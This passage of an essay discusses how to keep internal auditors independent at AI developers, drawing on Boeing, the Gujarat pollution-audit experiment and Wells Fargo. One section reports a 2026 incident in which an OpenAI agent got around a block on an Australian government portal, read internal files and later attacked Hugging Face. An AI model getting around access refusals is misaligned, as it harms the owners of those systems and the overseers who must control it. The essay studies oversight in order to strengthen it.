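In a doctoral dissertation, *The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships*, Chacko (2020) found no such effects. Experienced internal auditors in the United States and India judged the risk of fraud and of control failures. They were either career auditors or future managers, and they reported either to the audit committee chair or to the chief financial officer. Neither the career path nor its combination with the reporting line made a significant difference to their judgments. A null result can't prove that careers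 have no influence, but it makes the earlier findings less certain.

People may see training-ground auditors as less objective than others even if they aren't. Messier and colleagues found that outside accounting firms charged higher fees to companies that used internal audit as a training ground. To find out why, they ran an experiment with external auditors, who regarded training-ground auditors as less objective but no less competent. Accounting firms that trust internal auditors less may rely less on their work and do more of it themselves, which would explain the fees. This evidence concerns the internal auditors' reputation and doesn't show how they behave.

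Rotation also helps with the last of the four steps, acting on a finding. In *The value to management of using the internal audit function*, Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues (2018) found in a survey and an experiment that managers rely more on recommendations from training-ground auditors, mainly because they think these auditors have more natural ability. Suppose career auditors report 80 of 100 faults and managers fix half of them, while training-ground auditors report 60 and managers fix 70%. The company then fixes 40 faults with career auditors and 42 with training-ground auditors.

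These invented figures count all faults equally, which makes rotation look better than it is. The faults an ambitious auditor leaves out are likely to be those her future boss least wants to hear about, such as a flaw that would delay a launch. Under rotation, managers might fix more small problems while the board hears about fewer large ones.

An auditor's next job can also affect her successors' audits. Former external auditors who had moved into private industry told researchers that they felt able to control what auditors saw, according to the Smith School of Business. They knew the company's systems better than the auditors did, and they knew how audits worked. Someone who left an AI developer's audit team to run a product group would know which logs her old colleagues sample, how many they read and what makes them suspicious.

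### Reviews, raises and layoffs at Boeing

Boeing is a useful case because some of its employees are supposed to put the regulator's interests ahead of their employer's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, lets Boeing certify much of its own work. More than 1,000 Boeing staff, called unit members, inspect parts, witness tests and approve designs on the FAA's behalf. They are closer to certifiers than to internal auditors, because their approval is part of the production process and they don't report to Boeing's board. But they face the same conflict of interest as internal auditors, because refusing approval can delay the company that pays them.

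After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, Congress ordered an outside review of this arrangement. The expert panel read more than 4,000 pages of documents, considered seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews. FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, published in 2024, contains the panel's 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

Boeing had already tried to make the unit members more independent. In 2021 it separated the office that manages them from the design engineers and the business units. The next year it appointed an ombudsperson, a neutral party they could consult about problems at work. The panel found that the new structure gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere or retaliate, but that retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and furlough ranking, which affects whom the company sends home when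 it has too little work.

Some of the changes had little effect in practice. Several engineers told the panel that they had little or no contact with their new supervisors and continued to report to the old ones. Boeing's written procedures still described the previous structure. An auditor at an AI developer could be in the same position if the organisation chart showed her under the head of audit while the head of research still assigned her work.

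Boeing evaluates each engineer's work for the FAA once a year, and the engineer's company supervisor, who also has authority over the engineer's pay and career, takes part. The panel warned that this could erode the engineers' independence. It recommended that Boeing and the FAA consider whether excluding people outside the certification unit from these evaluations would protect the engineers better. Some employees also hesitated to report safety concerns because a manager could end up investigating a report from within his own chain of command.

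Staff described consequences that would be difficult to prove. Some unit members said that after they raised concerns about interference, their leaders treated them differently or they received new assignments they hadn't asked for. ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts* reports that some employees missed an expected raise after bringing up safety problems. Boeing responded that it strictly prohibits retaliation.

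Any one of these employees might have missed a raise for another reason, and interviews can't establish how often managers retaliated. The difficulty of ruling out other explanations also makes a policy against retaliation hard to enforce. A board can examine the record of a dismissal, but a raise of 2% instead of 5% looks like an ordinary management decision. On a salary of $200,000, the difference is $6,000 in the first year, and it carries over into every later year because future raises start from a lower base.

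The managers who make such decisions have their own incentives. The panel calculated from Boeing's shareholder documents that product safety accounted for only about 4% of executives' annual bonus for 2022. The rest depended on other measures, so a supervisor could lose more from a late aircraft than from a poor safety score. Boeing may have changed the formula since then.

The panel could not tell how well Boeing's reforms worked because the company produced no measurements of their effect when asked. According to a statement from the Senate Commerce Committee, interference was still occurring after the panel's report was published, and the FAA's administrator cut the time Boeing had to prepare an action plan from six months to 90 days. In September 2024, the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) stated that the agency accepted all 53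 recommendations and was tracking the completion of each one.

Regulators can also create pressure. FAA staff told the panel of cases in which their managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled unit members without consulting them. This shows employees who risk their careers to refuse an approval that refusing may achieve nothing. Auditors could reach the same conclusion if a board overrules them without hearing from them.

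### Paying auditors for accurate reports

The strongest evidence that incentives change what auditors report comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, India. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied factories required to have outside auditors measure their pollution every year. Each factory normally chose and paid its own auditor.

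The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could decertify them for false reports, and an audit firm could work for the same factory for no more than three years in a row. Despite these safeguards, factories shopped around for lenient auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

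The researchers worked with the regulator and covered 473 factories. They left about half under the usual system and changed several conditions for the others:

- They randomly assigned an auditor to each factory, which had to accept the choice.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
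- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Under the usual system, 29% of the readings falsely showed that a factory met the pollution standard. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than suspiciously low ones. The changes lowered the rate of false readings by 23 percentage points, to roughly 6%.

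About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the treated factories was also 0.21 standard deviations lower than it would otherwise have been. More honest reports reduced pollution because the regulator was prepared to act on them. The dirtiest factories improved the most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully about the factories where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore didn't come merely from hiring more honest people. This is encouraging for AI developers, because a company can change its auditors' incentives more easily than it can judge their character in an interview. But an auditor who was candid in her last job may not be candid in a new one with different incentives.

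Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so their experiment can't show how much any single part contributed. They do have some evidence, from outside the randomised comparison, that accuracy pay helped in the second year. They also explain why the parts probably needed one another:

- Higher fees alone would let auditors pocket the money and keep writing false reports.
- Repeated measurements alone would leave auditors wanting a reputation for leniency, because factories would still choose whom to hire.
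- Random assignment alone would not pay for a proper audit if the fee stayed too low.

The experiment also concerned outside auditors, who have many clients and don't depend on any one of them for their careers. An internal auditor has one employer, which decides her pay, her promotion and often her next assignment. She may therefore have a stronger incentive to please, but she can also see much more of the company than an outside auditor who visits three times a year.

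Repeated checks would be the easiest part for an AI developer to copy. It could hire a second team to redo a random 20% of its safety audits without telling the original auditors which ones. If an auditor softened five reports, there would be about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that the second team would recheck at least one of them, and for ten reports the chance would be about 89%. This would deter her only if the second team were likely to notice the softening.

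Paying auditors according to whether a second auditor confirms their findings is less certain to work for AI than for factory waste. A second chemist can measure the same pollutant at the same outlet. A second AI auditor can likewise rerun a capability test or recount the unread logs, but two honest auditors may disagree about whether a fault is "medium" or "high". If their pay depended on agreement, they might both choose the rating they expected the other to give. A developer could avoid this by tying pay to facts that someone can check, such as how many test runs an auditor completed and what the logs contained, and not to severity ratings.

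Other bonus formulas would cause different problems. A bonus for finishing before launch gives an auditor a reason to stop looking for faults. A bonus based on satisfaction scores from the teams she audits gives her a reason to be lenient, and a bonus for each fault she finds would encourage her to report trivial ones. A fixed salary avoids all three problems but gives her no financial reason to be thorough.

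### Company shares and careers at AI developers

Staff at AI developers often receive part of their pay in company shares. The experiments on internal auditors varied reporting lines and careers but not shareholdings, so the reasoning below is based on how shares pay out.

Suppose an auditor owns $1 million of her employer's shares and finds a fault three weeks before a launch. If she reports it, the launch will be delayed and the shares will fall by 3%, costing her $30,000. If she stays quiet, there is a 5% chance that the fault will cause an accident and halve the share price, which gives her an expected loss of $25,000. She therefore expects to be $5,000 better off if she stays quiet. If the chance of an accident were 10%, her expected loss from staying quiet would be $50,000, and she would do better financially by reporting the fault.

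Shares can thus make an auditor more careful about faults that would hurt the company. Alphabet's market value fell after Bard's public mistakes, which shows that investors sometimes punish a careless launch. But the value of an auditor's shares doesn't reflect most of the harm to outsiders. If a model helped someone cause a disaster, the victims' losses could be many times the value of the company, while she could lose no more than her million. She might also sell before anyone discovered the fault.

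Share options, which give an employee the right to buy shares at a fixed price, further encourage her to accept risk. An option to buy at $100 is worth $20 if she uses it when the shares trade at $120. If a launch goes well and the price rises to $180, she gains another $60. If it goes badly and the price falls to $60, she loses only the $20, and she would lose no more if the price fell further.

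Shares that an auditor has not yet received make the threat of dismissal much more powerful, even if the grant has nothing to do with her audit work. Companies commonly hand over shares in instalments, and employees who leave lose the remainder. If an executive dismissed an auditor who expected $600,000 in shares over the next three years, she could lose all of them along with her salary.

Paying auditors in cash instead of shares would remove the direct link between their pay and the share price. There is a precedent in oversight of AI developers, as the trustees who elect most of Anthropic's board have no financial stake in the company. Extending this to staff would be expensive. If an engineer could earn $300,000 in salary and $400,000 a year in shares on a research team, a developer would have to offer an auditor about $700,000 in cash to match it. Ten auditors would cost an extra $4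 million a year in cash. A developer that refused to pay this would probably lose good candidates to the teams they would have audited.

Paying auditors in cash also doesn't deal with shares they already own. An auditor recruited from the company's own safety team may have several years' worth. At a listed company, she could usually sell them before she starts, subject to insider trading rules. At a private company there may be no buyer, so the company could offer to buy the shares at a fixed price or keep her off audits that could affect a launch, though keeping her off those audits would waste much of her expertise.

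Careers at AI developers create the same problem as management training programmes, even without a formal programme. An engineer may spend two years on safety research and one on audit, then join a product team whose leaders may remember how she rated their last launch. The IIA's 12-month rule doesn't cover the job an auditor wants next, because it applies to the work she did before she joined audit.

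A developer could require auditors to wait a year before joining any team they have recently audited. This might barely limit an auditor's options at a company with hundreds of teams, but it could rule out every job she wants at a developer where three groups do nearly all the work on the most advanced models. The company could make the rule more bearable by guaranteeing her a position elsewhere in the company at the same pay, but if executives choose the position, they regain some influence over her.

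An auditor's career prospects outside the company can also affect her independence. Few companies need people who can audit advanced AI systems, so her next employer may well be a competitor, and she might worry that other developers will regard her as difficult. In Gujarat, a reputation for leniency helped auditors win customers until someone other than the customer began to assign the work. But a reputation for rigour might help an auditor if her next employer were a regulator or an independent evaluator.

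### Comparing the remedies

Each of the common remedies protects an auditor from some of these pressures and leaves others in place:

| Remedy | Pressure it reduces | Pressure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Board approval of dismissal | The chief executive can't remove the head of audit alone after a damaging report. | Executives may still influence raises, assignments and the jobs of other auditors. |
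| Cash pay | Auditors don't lose money when a finding lowers the share price. | Whoever decides salaries and bonuses can still reward silence. |
| Fixed terms | The head of audit knows that she will keep her job until a certain date. | She may want a renewal or another job at the company. |
| Outside selection | Managers can't choose the most agreeable auditors. | Managers may still control the auditors' pay and access. |

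Requiring the board to approve the head of audit's dismissal takes almost no resources, but the requirement would be more useful if it also covered her pay and annual review, since Boeing's engineers had more to fear from decisions about their pay and reviews than from being fired. She could then set her staff's pay without asking the managers they audit. Findings by Rose and colleagues suggest that directors should not reward auditors with promotion into management, even for good work.

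Fixed terms need careful design. If the head of audit serves three years and can then apply for another three, whoever approves the renewal has great influence over her in the third year. A single, non-renewable term of five or six years avoids this, but she will still be thinking about her next job towards the end. Gujarat's three-year limit on how long an auditor could work for the same factory didn't prevent false reports, because auditors who left one customer needed to find another.

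Outside selection comes closest to what worked in Gujarat, and it suits outside specialists better than permanent staff. A board committee could keep a list of qualified firms, choose one at random for each major audit, and pay it from a budget that executives don't control. If only two or three firms qualified, each would soon learn that it was likely to be chosen again, but it would have little to gain from pleasing managers, who wouldn't make the choice. Anthropic's trust already approves the reviewers of the company's Risk Reports. The trust could go further by choosing them itself, since a list that management draws up may include only reviewers friendly to management.

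A developer would probably do best to pay its permanent auditors in cash rather than shares, give the board control over their dismissal, and make them wait before joining teams they have audited. This combination is less well tested than the Gujarat package, and it would make recruiting harder. A developer that can't fill its audit team under these rules may have to relax some of them. The board should then know which auditors have shares or expect to return to product work, and keep them away from the launches where these conflicts of interest matter most.

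The board should also check whether the protections work. Boeing could not show that its protections did. Once a year, directors could compare the raises, assignments and departures of auditors who reported serious faults with those of their colleagues. A team of ten would be far too small for statistics, but directors could ask for an explanation in each case and speak to every auditor who left, without an executive in the room.

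## How findings are softened, graded and delayed

Even an auditor with a secure job and no company shares has to get her finding to the directors, and other people influence it on the way. She drafts it, discusses it with the team she audited, receives management's response and settles on a severity rating. The head of audit then summarises it for the board, and months later someone decides whether the team has fixed the fault. The finding's meaning can change at each stage without anyone writing anything false.

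### One finding on its way to the board

Suppose a developer uses AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. Its safety framework requires staff to review every high-priority alert about these agents within 24 hours. An auditor examines 240 alerts from the past three months and finds that staff met the deadline for 90 of them and never opened 60.

When she discusses her draft with the monitoring team, they show her records from a second system. Staff had used it to read 40 of the 60 alerts she had counted as unopened, though several days late, so she corrects the number to 20. The team's manager then asks her to write that staff reviewed more than 90% of the alerts. This is true, since 220 out of 240 is about 92%, but it hides that staff missed the deadline for 150 alerts.

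The auditor recommends that the company stop running the agents until the reviews are up to date. Management responds that it accepts the finding and will strengthen the review process by the end of the year. A director who sees the word "accepts" may not notice that management has rejected the recommendation.

Next, the manager argues for a "medium" rating because nobody has found any harm. But staff never opened 20 of the alerts that might have revealed harm, so the fault itself may be why none has been found. If the head of audit describes only high-rated findings to the board and counts the rest, lowering this rating by one step would mean that the board sees the finding only as part of a total.

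The finding can also lose its force after the board meeting. The team may close it by writing a new procedure that nobody follows, which the auditor would discover only if she tested a fresh sample of alerts. Management can ask for more time, and three 60-day extensions would delay the repair by about six months without the finding ever appearing as overdue.

The table compares the auditor's corrected draft with a version that has gone through all these stages:

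| Part of the finding | Auditor's wording | Softened wording | What the board can no longer see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Staff reviewed 90 of 240 alerts within the required 24 hours. They never opened 20, including 7 about agents trying to reach outside systems. | Staff reviewed more than 90% of alerts, and the timing of reviews could improve. | The company broke its own rule in 150 cases, and 7 of the unread alerts were about attempts to reach outside systems. |
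| Cause | The head of research moved three of the five reviewers to the launch team. | The monitoring team had limited resources. | An executive made this choice and could reverse it. |
| Consequence | An agent could have acted outside the company for weeks before anyone noticed. | The audit identified no harm. | Nobody had read some of the alerts that might have shown harm. |
| Rating | High | Medium | The finding itself, if the board receives details only of high-rated ones. |
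| Action | Stop running the agents until reviews are up to date. | Management will strengthen the review process by the end of the year. | The auditor wanted the agents stopped, and they are still running. |

Every softened sentence is true, so a director could check each one and find nothing wrong. She could learn what the original finding meant by asking how many reviews met the deadline, but the softened version doesn't mention a deadline.

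### How often executives press for changes

Larry Rittenberg, an emeritus professor at the University of Wisconsin, and Patricia Miller, a partner at Deloitte, surveyed about 500 North American heads of audit for *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015). They also ran a focus group and conducted 23 interviews, which according to Miller covered large companies, global organisations and government bodies. Accounting Today's *Corporate Pressure Threatens Objectivity of Internal Auditors* gives the main results:

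- 54.7% of the heads of audit said that someone had directed them to omit or modify an important finding at least once.
- 49.0% said that someone had directed them not to audit a high-risk area.
- 31.5% said that someone had directed them to audit a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against another person.

These figures don't show what share of findings executives change. "At least once" could mean a single conversation in a long career, and heads of audit who had experienced pressure may have been more willing to answer the survey. Richard Chambers, then head of the profession's institute, told the Journal of Accountancy that he wouldn't call such pressure commonplace, but that it was "not that uncommon, either".

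The Institute of Internal Auditors ran a larger survey in 2015, with 14,518 respondents of all ranks in 166 countries. According to CFO, 23% had felt pressure to suppress or significantly modify a finding they believed to be valid, and another 11% preferred not to answer. Rittenberg, who wrote the report, added the two figures to get a "pressure score" of 34%. This score is best read as an upper limit for the people surveyed, because it counts everyone who declined to answer as having felt pressure.

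Accounting Today's *Internal auditors confront ethical pressures* reports that 29% of heads of audit reported pressure and 5% declined to answer, compared with 20% and 14% of staff auditors. In each group, the two responses add up to 34%. Heads of audit may face more pressure because they negotiate with executives, or staff may face just as much and be more afraid to admit it.

Even the 29% is far below the 54.7% in the North American survey. The wording may explain part of the gap, since the global survey asked only about findings the auditors believed to be valid, and an instruction to modify a finding can be justified. The institute also recruited respondents through its own mailing lists, newsletters and social media, so they weren't a random sample. Both surveys are more than ten years old and are weak evidence of how often such pressure occurs at AI developers, but they do suggest that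 a developer should plan for it.

The pressure sometimes comes from people other than the managers under audit. Rittenberg told the Journal of Accountancy that some heads of audit had clashed with company lawyers, and that ineffective audit committees were sometimes to blame. A lawyer at an AI developer might understandably want softer language, because a written statement that the company ignored alerts could help someone sue it. But the directors still need to know about the alerts.

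### Telling a correction from a softening

A rule against changing drafts would make audits worse, because auditors make mistakes, especially with unfamiliar technology. Under such a rule, the auditor in the example would have told the board about 60 unopened alerts when there were 20. Managers who had a fair chance to correct the facts may also be more willing to fix the fault and give the auditors documents next time. Schuett cites a 2008 study by Merhout and Havelka that argues for a partnership between auditors and IT managers.

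A change to a finding is most clearly a correction when it rests on new evidence that the auditor can check. The records from the second system justified changing the number, regardless of who supplied them. The manager gave no evidence to justify replacing the missed deadlines with a statement that staff had reviewed more than 90% of the alerts. If the wording or rating changes but the evidence doesn't, someone should have to explain why.

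The direction of the changes is a less reliable sign. Managers have little reason to complain that a finding is too lenient, so even honest corrections will mostly make findings milder. Even if nine out of ten changes lowered a rating, directors couldn't conclude that managers were suppressing the truth. They would learn more by checking whether ratings fell more often in the weeks before a launch, and whether the auditors had received new evidence in those cases.

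The audit team could keep every draft and log each change of rating, with the name of the person who asked for it and the evidence that person supplied. The board could then see the log for any finding first rated "high". Managers who still disagreed could say so in their own response, without changing the auditor's text. This would add some paperwork, but far less than repeating the audit.

### What Wells Fargo's auditors told its board

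The US bank Wells Fargo had many of the formal protections that AI developers are now being urged to adopt. Its chief auditor, David Julian, reported to the chair of the board's audit committee and had a department of about 1,100 people. Yet for years the bank's directors received reassuring audit reports while branch employees, under pressure to meet sales goals, opened accounts that customers hadn't authorised. Regulators have estimated that there were millions of these accounts.

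The most detailed account of the auditors' role is the *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025), issued by the bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The OCC brought charges against Julian and against Paul McLinko, who led the audits of the retail unit. Both men disputed its conclusions.

Warnings reached McLinko and Julian early. In January 2013, a member of McLinko's staff told him that the head of the bank's investigations department still considered sales misconduct his biggest concern and linked much of it to sales goals. That August, McLinko received a report showing 822 cases in the retail unit in one quarter. Both men read about the problem in the *Los Angeles Times* in October. In November, McLinko received a notice that 177 bankers were suspected of faking deposits into new accounts and that the bank had dismissed 30 people.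 He later testified that he hadn't read all of it or shared it with Julian.

From 2014 to 2016, a management committee that Julian attended ranked sales practices among the bank's highest risks almost continuously. But the auditors' annual assessments for 2013, 2014 and 2015 praised the retail unit's risk management, controls and culture. Julian presented the 2013 assessment to directors in April 2014, with a rating of "satisfactory", about six months after the first newspaper article. In October 2015, his department privately concluded that the management of sales-practice risks needed improvement. The auditors did not give the board a negative rating until May 2017, after the retail unit had abolished its sales goals.

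An audit of how branches opened accounts shows how a scope change can mislead directors. It was the only audit planned between 2014 and 2016 that would have examined sales practices in the branches. In July 2015, the auditors told the board's audit committee that the audit would focus on "account-opening and sales practices". McLinko approved removing sales practices in October, but the committee received the old description again in November and in February 2016. Julian testified that he learned of the change only in March. A later report mentioned that the audit had focused on account opening, but not that part of the original plan was missing.

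Other statements were reassuring because of what the auditors hadn't examined. Julian's 2014 reports cited two audits as covering sales risks, but one covered telephone sales and the other online sales. In May 2015, shortly after Los Angeles sued the bank, he told the board's risk committee that the auditors had found nothing systemic, but they had not tested sales practices in the branches and so were unlikely to find a systemic problem there. The auditors also changed a planned audit of unfair and deceptive practices into "business monitoring", which followed the unit's risks without testing its controls.

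The retail unit also influenced the auditors' work. Its risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, edited a draft audit report, and her changes appeared in the final version. McLinko assured her and the head of the unit that they would see no "surprises" in a report to a board committee, and he told his staff he wanted the unit to see them more as partners than as auditors. An OCC examiner testified that auditors should be partners of the company, but not of the business they audit. This may be the right limit on the partnership Merhout and Havelka recommend. Auditors can share their methods and listen to objections, but the people under audit shouldn't decide what reaches the board.

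Softened findings can affect pay too. Julian sat on a committee that advised the board on whether to cut executives' bonuses for poor risk management. The OCC found no evidence that he raised three relevant criticisms from the OCC, an outside consultant and his own department in 2016. The committee's memo recommended reducing Russ Anderson's bonus by 4%, or $9,100.

Julian argued that directors already knew about the misconduct, and that repeating the same warnings would bury the important ones. This seems a reasonable concern, and it could explain why he didn't send another warning, but not why his department sent favourable ratings.

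Julian has a better argument about who deserved most of the blame. American Banker's *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off* quotes a May 2015 email in which an OCC examiner wrote that management was the issue and that focusing on audit gave managers a "free ride". The OCC also had a reputation to protect, having admitted in 2017 that it had failed to act in time. But although managers set the sales goals, auditors were supposed to tell directors whether the controls on sales worked. Days after the scandal broke in September 2016, Julian wrote in an email that he didn't think his department had tested for this kind of activity in the retail unit.

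The cases ended with small payments or none. The OCC initially sought $2 million from Julian and $500,000 from McLinko, and in January 2025 it imposed penalties of $7 million and $1.5 million. Both appealed. In April, the OCC (2025) announced settlements of $100,000 and $50,000, along with personal orders restricting the two men's future conduct. Russ Anderson's case ended in October with no payment. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2025) set aside the decision against her and stated that it did not settle the merits. According to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*, hers was the agency's last case against former executives of the bank.

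The settlements ended the appeals before a federal court could rule on the OCC's conclusions. The OCC's judgement that the auditors were reckless is therefore less certain than the emails, committee reports and testimony it cites.

### The OpenAI agent in an Australian government portal

AI developers have published little about how they report bad news internally, but many of the dates of one 2026 incident are public. In an internal test, OpenAI had an agent research public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, a statistics portal blocked the agent from some information, and the agent found a way around the block. The portal belonged to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

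Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament:

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal. | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally. | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public. | 83 |
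| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email. | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline. | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach. | 92 |

The first delay was mainly in detecting the Australian breach. OpenAI found it while reviewing billions of past agent runs, after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. If someone had noticed the breach within a few days, OpenAI would have known before the Hugging Face attack that its agents could break into other organisations' systems.

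The 29 days between 12 August and the email were a delay in reporting, which OpenAI attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. In October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the response "was not good enough". In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he says the company has learned that it is better to tell people early, even with partial information.

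OpenAI's email also shows how accurate wording can understate a problem. In it, OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability", explained that a model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions, and said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. OpenAI also disclosed that the model had read internal files, and it offered the agency a briefing. But an employee sorting public tips could easily have taken the email for another report of a weak server and missed that OpenAI's own agent had broken in.

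Services Australia rated the incident's impact as "low". This was reasonable if the rating reflected the data involved, which OpenAI described as aggregate health statistics and internal file names. It would be too low as a rating of OpenAI's controls, because an agent that ignores a refusal on a statistics website might do the same on a more sensitive system. An auditor could avoid this confusion by rating the harm done and the failed control separately.

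Rating incidents one at a time can also hide a pattern. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about security incidents in which its agents did things nobody had intended. If staff rated each of these "low" and reported only "high" incidents to the board, directors might hear about none of them, even though a hundred such incidents together would be strong evidence that the company did not reliably control its agents.

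The public timeline does not show when OpenAI's board, or the Safety and Security Committee that can halt its releases, learned of the breach. If the committee knew in August, it could have asked why the Australian government did not know. If it found out from the news, management alone decided to wait. An auditor could check when directors learned of the incident by comparing the security team's records with the board's papers. The security team is not an internal audit function, so this is not a case of executives overruling auditors.

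On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents, along with six reports, apparently none of them about this incident. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that incidents affecting third parties go on a "Slow Track", partly for security reasons. Its count of 84 days starts from the American date of the breach, 18 June. Some delay in telling the public makes sense, because publishing details of a weakness before its owner has fixed it could help attackers, but that reason hardly applies to telling a company's own directors.

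A developer could require staff to tell the board about any serious incident within, for example, three days of the first credible evidence, and to list what they don't yet know. Some reports would turn out to be false alarms, but the deadline would prevent managers from postponing bad news by finding more facts to check.

### Whistleblowing as a way around management

In the invented example, a reviewer on the monitoring team could bypass his manager and show the auditors the unopened alerts. To protect him, the auditors should keep his name confidential, and someone outside his chain of command should decide any complaint of retaliation. The auditors also need permission to investigate without first telling his manager why.

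These protections have limits. If only five people can see the alerts, the manager may guess who reported them as soon as an auditor asks for the log. The auditors can make this harder by requesting several logs as part of a routine audit. An anonymous report protects the employee better, but the auditors may then be unable to ask him which alerts matter or where the missing records are. Retaliation through assignments or raises is hard to prove, as Boeing's engineers found. Legal protection varies between countries, and a law about reporting crimes may not cover an engineer who reports that his employer broke its own safety policy.

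At Wells Fargo, the problem arose after employees had spoken up. In August 2013, a committee that included Julian, the head of audit, saw statistics from the bank's ethics hotline showing that the retail unit had the most reports per 1,000 employees, mostly about sales. His next annual assessment still rated the unit's risk management satisfactory.

Auditors therefore need a way to bypass their own superiors too. McLinko's employee passed on the investigators' warning in January 2013, and McLinko couldn't recall telling Julian about it. If the employee could have gone straight to the chair of the audit committee, the directors might have heard the warning nine months before the first newspaper article. Few auditors would use such a route often, because it means accusing their boss of withholding something. The committee chair could less confrontationally meet a few auditors below the top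 level each year and ask what they had left out of their reports.

Whistleblowers rarely learn what happens to their reports. Auditors could tell a whistleblower the date a director received the report, without revealing what the board discussed. A whistleblower who got no date within a month would know that the report had stalled and could contact a director directly.

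## How boards receive and act on audit findings

Even a finding that reaches the board unsoftened has little effect unless directors act on it. The illustrative figure for this last step was 0.8, meaning the board acts on four out of five serious findings it receives. Whether a real board matches that rate depends on how directors use their limited time and whether executives carry out the board's decisions.

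### What a committee does with a finding

Boards usually leave the detailed oversight of audit to a committee of a few directors. According to the Institute of Internal Auditors' *About the profession frequently asked questions*, this committee typically gives the head of audit "strategic direction, reinforcement, and accountability". She needs this support most after a damaging report, because she has to keep working with the people she has criticised.

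In the invented finding about AI agents, staff missed the 24-hour deadline for 150 of 240 alerts and never opened 20, after the head of research had moved three of the five reviewers to the launch team. This time the head of audit gives the committee the unsoftened finding, rated "high", and recommends stopping the agents.

The auditor presents her findings with the executives in the room, so that directors can hear their objections. The executives then leave, and the directors question her alone. These private sessions work best as a fixed item at every meeting. If directors hold one only when something seems wrong, executives will take it as a sign that the auditor has complained.

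In an experiment by Norman and colleagues, auditors gave audit committees more reassuring assessments than they gave management, so an auditor may answer no to a vague question such as "Any other concerns?" even when she has some. Directors will learn more by asking who wanted the rating changed, which records she couldn't get, and what she would audit next with another month. A director who can't judge the technical evidence can still ask what would have lowered the rating one step. A good answer refers to the company's own limit and to what the unread alerts might have revealed.

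The committee then needs a repair date, the name of the person responsible, and a test of whether the repair worked. For example, the auditor could check 60 randomly chosen alerts a month after the repair. If staff reviewed all 60 on time, directors can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of alerts are now reviewed late. Requests for more time should come back to the committee.

Management may instead accept the risk, perhaps arguing that moving the reviewers back would delay an important launch and that slow reviews are tolerable until December. If the head of audit escalates that decision to the board, the directors could order the agents stopped, openly loosen the 24-hour rule, or allow an exception that expires on a fixed date and covers only a few low-risk agents. The worst response is to "note" the finding and move on, because the company then keeps running the agents while breaking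 a rule that is still in force.

Audit committees have few meetings in which to hear findings and act on them. CFO describes the committee as a boss who comes to work about six times a year, and advises its chair to be readily available between meetings. If the six meetings were evenly spaced, a finding would wait a month on average and sometimes two, which is long enough for a developer to launch a model and sign up customers. If the auditor can reach the chair between meetings, the chair can bring the directors together within days.

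### The power to ask and the power to compel

A committee with only advisory powers can read the alert log, question the head of research and recommend stopping the agents. If the head of research refuses, the committee has to persuade the chief executive or the full board, whereas a committee with the power to give orders can stop the agents itself. A useful middle course is to require executives to answer the committee's recommendations in writing by a set date. They can still refuse, but they have to put their reasons on record.

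OpenAI's first Safety and Security Committee, formed in June 2024, included chief executive Sam Altman and made recommendations. Later that year, a new committee without Altman replaced it. Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* reports that the new committee could delay a release until its safety concerns were addressed. Zico Kolter chaired it, and the other key members were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel.

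Advice can have a considerable effect even when it isn't binding. Meta's Oversight Board is an outside body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two board members, reports that the board has made more than 200 binding decisions on whether posts stay up or come down, and more than 300 nonbinding recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta adopted about 75% of the recommendations wholly or in part.

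That seemingly high rate counts a small change in wording the same as an expensive change in policy. A company could accept 75 cheap recommendations and reject the 25 expensive ones, where the power to compel is most valuable. Its 75% acceptance rate would then be weak evidence of how it would respond to a recommendation to postpone a launch.

Directors who use this power should avoid designing the fix themselves. If the committee orders the company to buy a specific monitoring tool, the auditor will later have to tell her own bosses whether their choice was a mistake. She can judge the result more freely if the committee requires staff to read every alert within 24 hours and lets management decide how.

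### Independence, expertise and time

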